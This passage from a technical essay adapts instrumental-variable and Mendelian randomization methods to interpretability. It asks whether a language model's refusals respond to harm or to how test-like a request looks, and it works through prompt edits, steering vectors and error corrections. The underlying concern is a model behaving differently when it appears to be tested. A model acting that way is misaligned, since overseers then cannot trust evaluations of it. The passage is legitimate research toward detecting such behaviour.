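Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron respond and what it adds to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron's output promotes the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This seems to count against the long-held view that most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

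This result is encouraging for interpretability, but it does not rule out leakage between related concepts. Harm and test-likeness are related, at least in the texts people use to train and test models. A neuron that promotes a concept such as "this request is suspicious" could raise both readings without counting as a neuron that contributes two unrelated concepts. The sparse autoencoder experiments concern correlated features, which are often related in meaning too, so both sets of results can be right.

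How many neurons count as mixed also depends on where one concept ends and the next begins. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and therefore classify neurons by their function in the network. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest, though some combine unrelated functions. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Random text contains few harmful requests and few harmless requests that look like tests, so a description could do well on this comparison and still fail to distinguish between the two.

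In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contrasts a network that groups related things together with one that folds unrelated things into the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of the evidence that networks fold unrelated things together. If that is right, unrelated features should leak into each other less than many people feared. Related features would still be grouped, so a researcher trying to separate two of them would find that the network has partly combined them.

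Clean neurons would not guarantee clean probes either, because a probe on the residual stream reads a direction to which thousands of neurons contribute, and training can combine them in any proportion that predicts the label. Using single neurons as readings would avoid this step, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually matched human labels of harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could still be closer to a quantity that the network uses, since a neuron's output feeds directly into the rest of the computation, but the detection scores don't measure that. For attribution, researchers need to measure how much a reading of harm changes with test-likeness when harm itself stays the same, and the 1% figure has little bearing on this.

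## Whether prompts, edits and steering can serve as instruments

To measure how a harm reading changes with test-likeness alone, a researcher has to change test-likeness without changing harm. Epidemiologists rely on genetic inheritance for changes of roughly this kind. Interpretability researchers can make their own, because they control both the text a model reads and the activations it computes. They should therefore have many candidate instruments, but each one still has to shift the features and be unrelated to confounders. The hardest condition to meet is exclusion, which requires the instrument to affect behaviour only through the features in the regression.

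### Ordinary prompts

The earlier comparison with genetics matched each genetic variant to a request because each supplies one row of data. But a variant's row records changes, in this case how much the variant raises body mass index and blood pressure, while a request's row records the levels of the probe readings and refusal score for one text. Requests with high harm readings also differ from other requests in topic, length, style and origin, any of which may affect refusal.

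A regression across ordinary prompts therefore has no instruments and is only an errors-in-variables regression, meaning an ordinary regression whose explanatory variables contain noise. The algebra used for that noise in genetics still applies, but the regression lacks the protection against unmeasured confounders that instruments provide there.

Treating each request as its own instrument would not remove the bias, because the first stage of two-stage least squares would reproduce every reading exactly, including its error, and the second stage would be the same as the ordinary regression. The source of each request, such as a safety benchmark or a log of everyday chats, would be a coarser instrument. It predicts test-likeness well, but benchmark requests also differ in layout and vocabulary, so the exclusion restriction almost certainly fails.

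### Randomised edits

Prompt edits come closest to genetic variants, because the researcher decides which requests receive them. Carried over from genetics, the method would have four steps:

1. Collect a set of base requests and write a list of edits, such as adding a sentence about an evaluation or replacing a household chemical with a poison.
2. Run each base request with and without each edit or, if that costs too much, choose at random which requests receive which edit.
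3. For each edit, average the change in every probe reading and the change in the refusal score.
4. Across the edits, regress the changes in refusal on the changes in the readings, without an intercept.

Running both versions of a request has an advantage over using inherited genetic variants as instruments, because no one can observe the same person with and without a variant. Comparing the two versions cancels anything the base request contributes equally to both.

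Averaging over many requests also removes most of the noise. Suppose wording adds an independent error with variance 0.5 to each harm reading. The change between the two versions of one request then has an error variance of 1, but the average change over 1,000 requests has an error variance of only 0.001. Adding base requests is like adding people to a genetic study, and adding edits is like adding genetic variants.

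The method also corrects for any error that the edits do not change. In the earlier example, the harm reading picked up graphic language, which itself raised refusal, and ordinary regression gave coefficients of 1.241 for harm and −0.193 for test-likeness. If the edits change harm and test-likeness but not graphic language, the method gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 0. It does not correct for leakage, however. When half of test-likeness leaks into the harm reading, an edit that raises test-likeness by 1 also raises the harm reading by 0.5, and the regression still gives test-likeness a false coefficient of −0.5.

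The edits must also move the features in different proportions. The four invented edits below all raise harm by about 1.25 times as much as test-likeness. The last two columns show the change in refusal in two models, one that responds only to harm (with an effect of 1) and one that responds only to test-likeness (with an effect of 1.25).

| Edit | Change in harm | Change in test-likeness | Change in refusal, harm only | Change in refusal, test-likeness only |
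|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two models differ by about 0.01 at most. If each change in refusal has a standard error of 0.03, the coefficient on harm has a standard error of 1.7, even when the changes in the readings are measured exactly. If the changes in the readings also have independent standard errors of 0.03, the ordinary F-statistic for harm is about 550 and the conditional F-statistic is about 1.

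A fifth edit that raises harm by 0.10 and test-likeness by 0.60 would raise refusal by 0.10 in the first model and by 0.75 in the second. Adding it reduces the standard error of the harm coefficient from 1.7 to 0.05 and raises the conditional F-statistic to about 46. So one well-chosen edit can improve precision more than many similar ones. Someone trying to write alarming requests will probably produce edits like the first four, so the list should also include dangerous requests in casual language and harmless ones laid out like benchmark questions.

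### What else an edit changes

Replacing a household chemical with a poison makes a request more harmful, but it also introduces rarer words, changes the topic and perhaps makes the writer sound more expert. If one of these other changes affects refusal and no probe measures it, the exclusion restriction fails. Randomising which requests are edited does not fix this, because the edit still introduces the other changes.

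Genetic variants also have side effects, but they weren't designed with a disease in mind. Some genetic methods tolerate side effects by assuming they are unrelated to how strongly a variant changes the exposure. This assumption is harder to believe for edits. A person who wants to make a request more harmful will tend to use more violent words the more harmful the request is meant to be, and there is no random process like genetic inheritance to break that link.

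In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They asked a language model to change only one attribute of each answer, such as sentiment, but the rewrites also corrected typos and altered the tone. When they had the answers rewritten again to restore the original sentiment, the rewards did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had changed something else that affected the rewards.

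Their remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second and leave out the original. Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 to the reward and correcting typos adds 1. A negative answer full of typos scores 0, its positive rewrite scores 3, and the negative rewrite of that rewrite scores 1. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 3, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 2, because neither has typos.

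The correction rests on the assumptions that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Typos satisfy the first assumption well enough, but violent vocabulary would not, because a rewriter adds it when making a request more harmful and removes it when making the request safer. Rewriting twice therefore removes the side effects of rewriting itself, but not the effects of related features that change with the attribute. Reber and colleagues present their theorem as showing only that the method works under some conditions.

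Another approach is to control statistically for whatever else changed. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generated texts that differed in a chosen feature to estimate its effect on readers. They point out that randomly assigning the texts to readers does not make the texts differ in that feature alone. Controlling for a full numerical summary of each text doesn't work either, because the summary includes the feature, so texts with the same summary would not differ in it. A cruder summary leaves some of the other differences uncontrolled.

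They therefore remove from the summary whatever the feature predicts and control for what remains. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the most the other features can still differ between the two groups of texts and L is the largest change in the outcome per unit of those features. If δ is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The bound can be used to decide how clean an edit has to be, although nobody can observe δ directly.

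In simulations with 607,500 generated texts, the method reduced both the bias and the overall error compared with controlling for the full summary. The test somewhat favoured the method, because Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcomes from the same cleaned summaries they used as controls. Side effects that the cleaning had removed could not affect those outcomes.

### Steering at the probe's own layer

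Steering skips the text and adds a vector v to the activation h, usually at one layer and with a strength α. A linear probe at the same layer has the reading w·h + c, where w·h means the weighted sum of the activations. After steering, the reading is

w·(h + αv) + c = w·h + c + α(w·v)

The reading therefore changes by α(w·v). The researcher trained w and chose α and v, so this change needs no estimation and is the same for every request. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses the corresponding quantity for all the directions the researcher did not mean to change, and calls it the collateral change.

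Unlike a variant's estimated effect on an exposure, the change in a reading contains no sampling error at all, and even two closely related probes pose no weak-instrument problem of the usual kind. Only the change in behaviour remains to be estimated. (This holds for the tokens of the prompt. Once the model starts writing, steering also changes which words it writes, and the readings on those words change for that reason as well.)

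Steering can change the reading by an exactly known amount and still change the feature by a different amount. If the correct weights are w and the trained weights are ŵ = w + d, steering by αv changes the reading by α(ŵ·v) and the feature by α(w·v). Suppose the reading for harm rises by 1 while true harm rises by 0.5. If each unit of true harm raises refusal by 1, refusal rises by 0.5, and a researcher who divides this by the change in the reading reports an effect of 0.5 instead of 1. The ratio is the same for every request, so testing more requests cannot reveal the mistake.

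Steering along a probe's own weights also makes the relevance test uninformative. Such steering always raises the probe's reading, because ŵ·ŵ is positive for any weights, so even a probe trained on randomly assigned labels would pass the test.

Successful steering does not show that the direction is right either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test on three traits in two models, in which each trial added a random unit vector at right angles to the steering vector. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in behaviour was very small, between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations. Many different vectors therefore steer about equally well, and behaviour alone cannot identify the one that corresponds to the feature.

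For small changes, steering changes behaviour by about α(g·v), where g is the vector of weights relating the activation to behaviour. Part of g works through the features in the regression, and r is the remainder. Exclusion requires r·v to be zero. The remainder can be large because the activation has several thousand coordinates and the regression has only a handful of features.

With many steering vectors, the regression across them returns

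b = (ŴVŴ′)⁻¹ŴVg

where V is the average of vv′ over the vectors. This is the earlier formula for linear readings with V in place of C, the covariance of the activations. The correlations that people create by writing harmful requests in the style of tests drop out, and the researcher chooses the ones that replace them. Errors in Ŵ remain.

The side effects of random vectors are unrelated to the changes in the readings, except where a vector overlaps with the probes' weights. This makes random vectors appealing as instruments, but they hardly affect behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models and had another model score the answers on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007, while the smallest change the design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12. An analysis based on random vectors would therefore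 need far more data, and vectors that do affect behaviour tend to have side effects.

### How large the side effects are

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector for each of ten personality traits by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show or suppress the trait and taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They then steered with the "Nervous" vector alone, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for nervousness and carelessness.

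| Steering strength | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At full strength, steering toward nervousness raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, which is 18% of the effect on nervousness. Feng, Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering stays well targeted even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). That is reasonable for someone who wants a nervous character, but 18% can matter a great deal for attribution. If nervousness had no effect on some outcome and carelessness had an effect of 1 per point, an analysis that included only nervousness would attribute an effect of 0.18 per point to it.

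The proportion also varies with the strength. At a strength of 1 it was 24%, so a fixed correction of 18% would not work at every strength. If the Careless and Nervous vectors both had unit length, a reading along the Careless vector at the steered layer would have moved 60% as much as one along the Nervous vector. The scales are not strictly comparable, but this suggests that an exact change in a reading may be a poor guide to the change in the answers.

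The same experiments allow a rough calculation of the resulting bias. At a strength of 1, the Nervous vector lowered the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer from 25.3% to 21.1%, and the Careless vector raised it to 29.1%. The Careless vector also raised carelessness by 81 points. If that increase accounts for its whole effect on safety, the 7.7 points of carelessness that the Nervous vector added would have raised the share of unsafe answers by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect of nervousness would then be −4.6 points rather than −4.2. The bias is small here, but a proper calculation would also need the Careless vector's effect on nervousness and would have to account for the eight other traits.

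Feng, Zhao and colleagues offer a second pair as evidence that the traits are causally independent. With "Outgoing" steering held constant, each unit of "Compassionate" steering raised agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. They call the effect on extraversion negligible, but it is 11% of the effect on agreeableness, not so far below the 18% for the overlapping pair.

Side effects are common across a wider range of behaviours. Ong and colleagues used about 50 steering directions in each model and measured 67 behaviours. On average, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 33% and 50% of the others, or roughly 22 to 33 behaviours. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. When two directions each significantly affected the other's behaviour, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B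 towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The overlap of A with B is the same as the overlap of B with A, so overlap cannot explain why steering A and steering B have side effects of opposite sign on each other. Consistent with this, similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A reading at the steered layer does not capture everything that happens between that layer and the answer, and any uncaptured part that also affects the outcome violates the exclusion restriction.

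Stronger steering makes this worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on six benchmarks fell steadily as the collateral change grew, with correlations below −0.9.

Reversing the steering vector is a partial check for side effects. If steering causes general damage to the model, +α and −α should change behaviour in the same way, and taking half the difference between the two results removes the effect of that damage. A side effect that comes from a related concept changes sign with the vector, so it remains after the subtraction. Both kinds of side effect probably occur. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, weak steering improved some unrelated scores, and reversing the direction removed or reversed some of these gains, which suggests that related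 concepts were involved.

### Steering around the other features

If steering towards harm also raises test-likeness, an obvious remedy is to choose a vector that moves one reading and leaves the other where it is. Let the two probes have weights of length 1 and an overlap w₁·w₂ of 0.6. Steering along w₁ raises the harm reading by 1 and the test-likeness reading by 0.6. Subtracting the overlapping part gives

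v = w₁ − 0.6w₂

which changes test-likeness by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and harm by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. To raise harm by a full unit, the researcher has to divide v by 0.64, which makes it 1.25 times as long as w₁. At an overlap of 0.95 it would have to be 3.2 times as long. The researcher therefore pays for a large overlap with stronger steering, and so with more side effects elsewhere.

The steering vector is orthogonal only to the test-likeness probe's weights. If those weights are wrong by d₂, steering still changes true test-likeness by −α(d₂·v), but the probe's reading doesn't change. Steering may also change the activation along any of the thousands of other directions, and later layers may mix the two features again.

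In practice the method helps somewhat. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends making the vectors orthogonal, or at right angles to one another, before steering several traits together, but acknowledges that interference remains. For warmth and sycophancy, the training data contained hardly any answers that were warm without being sycophantic, and making the vectors orthogonal doesn't add the missing examples. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that strict orthogonality among personality vectors reduced their dependence on each other but made steering much less effective, because the adjusted vectors push activations outside their natural range. That explanation seems plausible, and it would be a reason to distrust the estimates too, since a model's response to activations that never normally occur may be poor evidence of its ordinary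 behaviour.

### Mutations as instruments on a neural network

The closest existing study applied Mendelian randomization to networks that read DNA. These networks take a sequence of DNA letters and predict, among other things, how strongly several proteins called transcription factors will bind to it. Malina, Cizin and Knowles (2022), in *Deep mendelian randomization*, wanted to know whether such a network had learned that the binding of one protein causes the binding of another. Their method, DeepMR, makes artificial mutations and uses them as instruments:

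1. Choose DNA sequences at random.
2. Replace each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives, which gives 300 mutated versions of a 100-letter sequence.
3. Predict the binding of both proteins for the original and every mutated version.
4. Subtract the original prediction from each mutated one to get the mutation's effect on each protein, with a standard error.
5. Keep only the mutations that clearly affect the first protein, the exposure.
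6. Run Mendelian randomization on these mutations to get one causal estimate for each sequence.
7. Combine the estimates from all the sequences into an overall effect.

A network gives the same prediction every time, so the standard errors need another source. Malina and colleagues trained several networks from different random starting points and measured how much their predictions varied. For a mutation they used the variance of the difference between the two predictions:

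var(mutated) + var(original) − 2cov(mutated, original)

If each prediction has a variance of 4 across the networks and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 0.8. Adding the variances gives 8 because it ignores the correlation. The networks mostly give similar estimates of the mutation's effect, even when their estimates of the level of binding differ.

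The same idea would suit probes. A researcher could retrain a probe many times and record how much each edit's effect on the reading varies. This variation would measure part of the error in the probe's direction, which ordinary confidence intervals leave out. The method would miss any error that all the retrained probes share, such as leakage due to correlated labels.

The tests of DeepMR used simulated sequences with a known causal effect, in four scenarios with 50 simulations each. The first scenario had no confounding. In the second, a random factor unrelated to the sequence affected both proteins. In the third, a third protein with its own binding site in the sequence affected both. The fourth combined the two confounders. Each simulation used 10,000 sequences to train the networks and 1,000 others to estimate effects. The tests compared two versions of Mendelian randomization: a plain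 average of the ratio estimates, and MR-Egger, which adds an intercept to absorb the average side effect of the mutations.

| Measure | No confounding | Random | Sequence-dependent | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², MR-Egger | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| R², average ratio | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Overall coverage, MR-Egger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall coverage, average ratio | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
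| Average coverage for single sequences | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

R² measures how closely the estimated overall effects followed the true ones across the simulations, and coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true effect. The high R² values are less impressive than they look because the simulated effects came from two groups, centred on settings of 1 and 10, and a method that could only tell strong effects from weak ones would still score well.

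Coverage is more informative about exclusion. Under sequence-dependent confounding, the overall coverage of the average ratio fell from 100% to 86% (43 of 50 simulations), while MR-Egger missed the true effect only once. These intervals were wide because they extended two standard deviations of the between-sequence variation in each direction. For single sequences, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 87% of the time on average, even without confounding. Sequence-dependent confounding left that average unchanged, but more simulations had very low coverage.

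The two kinds of confounding differ in whether a mutation can affect the confounder. A mutation cannot alter a random factor, so that factor cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. But a mutation can fall in the third protein's binding site and so affect the outcome by another route. An edit that changes an unmeasured feature of a prompt also affects the outcome by another route.

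Malina and colleagues then applied DeepMR to BPNet, an existing network that predicts the binding of four proteins involved in turning ordinary cells into stem cells. They trained five copies and estimated the effects for all 12 ordered pairs of proteins, using 2,000 sequences. Two of the proteins, Oct4 and Sox2, appeared to increase each other's binding and that of a third, Nanog. BPNet's developers had already proposed this on other grounds. The agreement is encouraging but provides only limited confirmation, because both analyses used the same data and essentially the same network. The effects also varied greatly between sequences, and for Nanog the range included zero.

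In DeepMR, the exposure and outcome are both outputs of the network, and neither feeds into the other, so the estimates describe what the network has learned about cells. A researcher who studies refusal instead wants to know what happens inside the network. A probe reading is also only a side output, so an edit can change both the reading and the refusal through a shared earlier computation, even if nothing later in the network uses what the probe reads.

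DeepMR also handles one exposure at a time. Adding the third protein as a second exposure would make its influence a measured effect instead of a violation of exclusion. But step 5 selects mutations for their effect on the first protein. If the two binding sites are separate, mutations in each site affect the binding of one protein, and the researcher could select some from both. If the sites overlap, as in the combined site for Oct4 and Sox2, most mutations weaken the binding of both proteins. The exposures would then have high F-statistics but low conditional F-statistics, as in the table of edits.

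### Enough instruments, and imperfect ones

To separate the effects of several causes, a regression needs at least as many instruments as causes, and the instruments must move the causes in that many independent ways (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025, *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression*). Ten edits that all change harm and test-likeness in the same ratio count as one instrument, so they cannot separate the effects of these two causes.

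Steering directions may also provide too few independent instruments. Ong and colleagues had about 50 directions in each model, but a single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the directions' effects. By a standard measure, the effects had fewer than five effective dimensions. Some weaker independent variation remains, but a researcher who used these directions to separate the effects of ten properties of an answer would probably have very weak instruments.

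The whole activation has thousands of coordinates, too many for any realistic list of edits to separate. Probes reduce it to a few readings. Lin and colleagues show that exclusion can hold for a full variable but fail for such a summary of it. This happens if an instrument also moves a part of the variable that the summary omits, and that part affects the outcome. They solve this by building the summary from the instruments. For edits, this would mean measuring how each edit changes the full activation, finding the few directions that account for those changes, and using positions along them as the exposures.

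This would deal with omitted parts of the activation at that layer, provided the edits affect refusal only through that activation. However, the directions need not correspond to harm, test-likeness or any other named feature. In the linear case, Lin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the relevant causes only up to an unknown mixture. That is enough to find a change that raises the outcome, which was their aim, but not to identify which feature is responsible.

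If exclusion fails by a limited amount, a researcher can still calculate a range for the effect. Watson, Penn and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments*, allow each instrument a direct effect on the outcome and ask the user for a limit τ on their combined size, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares. With one feature and independently randomised edits, let P be the sum of the squared changes in the feature, Q the sum of the squared changes in refusal, and R the sum of the products of the two. The effect then lies within

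R/P ± √(P(τ² − Q) + R²) / P

In an invented example, one edit raises harm by 0.6 and refusal by 0.5, while another raises harm by 0.8 and refusal by 0.3. Dividing the change in refusal by the change in harm gives an estimated effect of 0.83 from the first edit and 0.38 from the second. These estimates cannot both be right, so at least one edit must affect refusal other than through harm.

| Limit on direct effects, τ | Possible effect of harm |
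|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | None fits the data |
| 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 to 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 0.60 | −0.02 to 1.10 |

The limit on the direct effects must be at least 0.22 to fit the data, but the data don't determine its true value. If the direct effects are 0.5, the range calculated with a limit of 0.30 can exclude the true effect. It is therefore sensible to calculate how large the direct effects would have to be to change the conclusion, which in this case is that harm raises refusal and holds unless they exceed 0.58.

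In simulations, the ranges contained the true effect in 683 of 684 settings, and in over half of the trials they also showed its sign. However, Watson and colleagues had set τ to 1.1 times its true value, which no one would know in practice. They also provide a test of whether a single effect can explain the changes that all the instruments produce. They point out that passing this test is weak evidence for exclusion. If every edit adds violent words in proportion to the harm it adds, all the edits give the same wrong estimate of the effect.

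Their method covers one cause, and they leave several to future work, but the algebra suggests what would happen with two. In the table of edits, harm had a true effect of 1. If combined direct effects can be as large as 0.1 and every change is measured exactly, the four similar edits are consistent with any effect of harm from about −4.7 to 6.7. Adding the fifth edit, under the same limit, narrows the range to between 0.83 and 1.17. Small failures of exclusion therefore produce a much wider range when the edits are too similar, and larger samples do not narrow it.

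## Checks and corrections for noisy readings

A researcher who has only ordinary requests and no clean edits can still check how vulnerable a joint regression is to noise and try to correct for it. Most of the methods come from genetics, epidemiology and economics. Nearly all of them require knowing how large the errors are and whether they are related to each other, which cannot be learned from the readings alone.

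### Conditional reliability

In the running example, harm and test-likeness have a correlation of 0.8, the harm reading has an error variance of 0.5, and the test-likeness reading is exact. The harm reading has a reliability of 0.67. Its conditional reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true harm after removing whatever the other readings already account for:

conditional reliability = 1 − e₁ / R₁

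Here e₁ is the error variance of the harm reading, and R₁ is the variance left after regressing the harm reading on the other readings. In the example R₁ is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, which gives a conditional reliability of 0.42. If the features were correlated at 0.95, only 0.0975 of the variance in harm would remain and the conditional reliability would be 0.16. The ordinary reliability is 0.67 in both cases. If the errors are classical and independent across probes, conditional reliability is also the fraction of a feature's own effect that its coefficient keeps, which is why the harm coefficient was 0.419.

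The ratio R₁/e₁ corresponds to the conditional F-statistic in genetics. It is 1.7 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.2 at 0.95. The usual threshold of 10 corresponds to a conditional reliability of 0.9. The harm probe would need an ordinary reliability of 0.96 to reach that threshold at a correlation of 0.8.

Probe users have to estimate e₁, for example from several paraphrases of each request or from several retrained probes. These estimates leave out any error that all the paraphrases or probes share, so the conditional reliability calculated from them is likely to be too high.

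A low conditional reliability, like a low conditional F-statistic, shows only that bias is possible, because the bias also depends on the true effects. The harm reading has a conditional reliability of 0.42 in every row of this table.

| True effect of harm | True effect of test-likeness | Coefficient on harm | Coefficient on test-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.419 | 0.465 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.419 | −0.465 |
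| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.733 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A reading with high conditional reliability can still have a biased coefficient. The test-likeness reading is exact, so its conditional reliability is 1, but its coefficient shows the false effect. Wu, Kang and Ye (2024) describe a similar problem in genetics in *A More Credible Approach to Multivariable Mendelian Randomization*. An exposure can have a large conditional F-statistic and still have an unreliable estimate, because the instruments are weak for some other combination of exposures in the model. They therefore judge the whole analysis by its weakest combination.

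Conditional reliability also does not detect leakage. If half of test-likeness leaks into an otherwise exact harm reading, the reading has no random noise, so its conditional reliability is 1, but test-likeness still gets a false coefficient of −0.5.

### What a collinearity check settles

Checking for collinearity is easier, because it requires no knowledge of the measurement errors. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) did this in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They asked eight language models to predict how members of American demographic groups had answered survey questions, and compared the predictions with the real answers. A model asked about Black Republicans might use both identities or effectively ignore one. To find out which, they regressed the model's errors for the pair (the predicted minus the real share for each answer) on its errors for each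 identity alone. Coefficients of 1 and 1 would mean that the model had combined the identities, and coefficients of 1 and 0 that it had used only one.

The two coefficients typically summed to about 1, with most of the total on one identity. Correlation between the regressors can produce such an uneven split by itself, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos dropped the roughly 6% of cases where the regressors' cosine similarity exceeded 0.95 in absolute value, and grouped the rest by similarity. The results for GPT-4o-mini in the least and most similar groups follow.

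| Size of the cosine similarity | Median total of the coefficients | Median share of the larger coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Collinearity made the split between the regressors more uneven but did not change the total. The split was uneven even where the regressors were easy to tell apart, so collinearity explains only part of the unevenness.

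The check is much less informative about measurement error, because noise lowers the observed similarity. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, and each is read with a reliability of 0.67 and independent errors, their readings will have a correlation of only 0.63. The readings would easily pass the 0.95 limit, even though a regression would have great difficulty separating the two features.

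Regressors can also share a component. All of a model's errors in this study include its error for the average American, which is 80 to 100% as large as the pair's error. If the model combined identities perfectly, the pair's error would equal the sum of the two single errors minus this shared part. Where the shared part makes up most of the errors, the coefficients would add up to about 1 even with perfect combination. Their total is therefore most informative where the two single errors are least similar. A rough calculation suggests that perfect combination would give a total of at least 1.5 there, well above the observed 1.02, if the unshared parts are unrelated and equally large. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also repeated their main comparison with a correction for the shared part, and still found that the models mostly used one identity.

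### Subtracting the error covariance

A researcher who knows E, the covariance table of the errors, can undo the bias directly:

1. Calculate V, the covariances among the readings, and c, their covariances with refusal.
2. Subtract E from V, which leaves the covariances among the true features.
3. Solve (V − E)θ = c for the true effects θ.

In the running example, V contains variances of 1.5 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from the first variance gives

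θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ = 1

0.8θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.8

and the solution is θ = (1, 0), as it should be.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 requests, normally distributed variables and a known E, the 95% interval for test-likeness typically runs from −0.59 to 0.59 with the correction and from 0.18 to 0.75 without it. The corrected interval is about twice as wide, but it is centred on the true value, 0.

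With strongly correlated features, V − E can come close to having no inverse, and small sampling errors then produce very large estimates. Wu and colleagues stabilise the calculation in their genetic version by replacing M, the matrix left after the subtraction, with M + φM⁻¹, where φ is a small positive number. If φ is 0.01, the inverse falls from 100 to about 1 for a combination of exposures whose entry in M is 0.01, but only from 1 to 0.99 for one whose entry is 1. The well-measured combinations therefore hardly change, and the poorly measured ones no longer dominate. The drawback is some shrinkage in the poorly measured combinations, which include the difference between two similar exposures.

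If the errors also enter the outcome, c needs a correction too. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) regresses the change in an essay's measured state on its starting state. An error in the starting state affects both sides of that regression, so the study subtracts an error term from the covariance as well as from the variance. This correction can move the slope in either direction. A harm reading that picks up graphic language has a similar problem, because graphic language also affects refusal. Correcting for this would require knowing how strongly graphic language affects refusal, which is as hard to find out as the effect of harm.

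Wu and colleagues treat the error variances as known. Even if a researcher has measured the errors accurately, subtraction can go wrong because it assumes classical errors, which are correlated with the reading but not with the true value. Trained probes often don't make errors of this kind. A probe fitted to harm labels by least squares makes errors that are correlated with true harm but not with its reading.

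Readings from the earlier probe that combined a noisy copy of harm with test-likeness gave the correct coefficients, 1 for harm and 0 for test-likeness, without any correction. If a researcher compares these readings with exact labels, finds a mean squared error of 0.209, and subtracts it from the variance of the readings, the coefficients become −2.57 and 2.86. In this case the researcher would have a warning, because the corrected table implies an impossible correlation of 1.05 between the features.

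Removing noise can also make the effect of leakage worse. A harm reading with an error variance of 0.5 and half of test-likeness added to it gave coefficients of 0.419 for harm and 0.256 for test-likeness. Subtracting the correct amount of noise changes these to 1 and −0.5. The harm coefficient is now right, but the false effect of test-likeness has changed sign and nearly doubled in size.

A better method, regression calibration, uses hand labels for a random subset of the same requests. The researcher regresses the harm labels on all the readings in that subset, then replaces every harm reading with its fitted value. In the running example, the fitted value is 0.419 times the harm reading plus 0.465 times test-likeness, and regressing refusal on fitted harm and test-likeness gives coefficients of 1 and 0. The method corrects for leakage as well as noise, and random mistakes in the labels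 do not bias the result because the labels are the outcome of the calibration regression. It does not work if the probe's error itself affects refusal, or if the labels measure something other than the harm the researcher has in mind.

### Likelihood and Bayesian methods

Geneticists often prefer methods that build the errors into the fit. For each variant, let g_Y be the estimated effect on the outcome, s its standard error, g the estimated effects on the exposures, and E the covariance of the errors in g. The researcher chooses the θ that minimises

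Q(θ) = Σ (g_Y − θ′g)² / (s² + θ′Eθ)

where the sum runs over the variants. The numerator is the squared gap between the observed and predicted outcome effects. The denominator is the size that gap should have on average if θ is right, since errors in g contribute θ′Eθ to it. An ordinary regression minimises the numerator and ignores the fact that larger effects also produce larger gaps.

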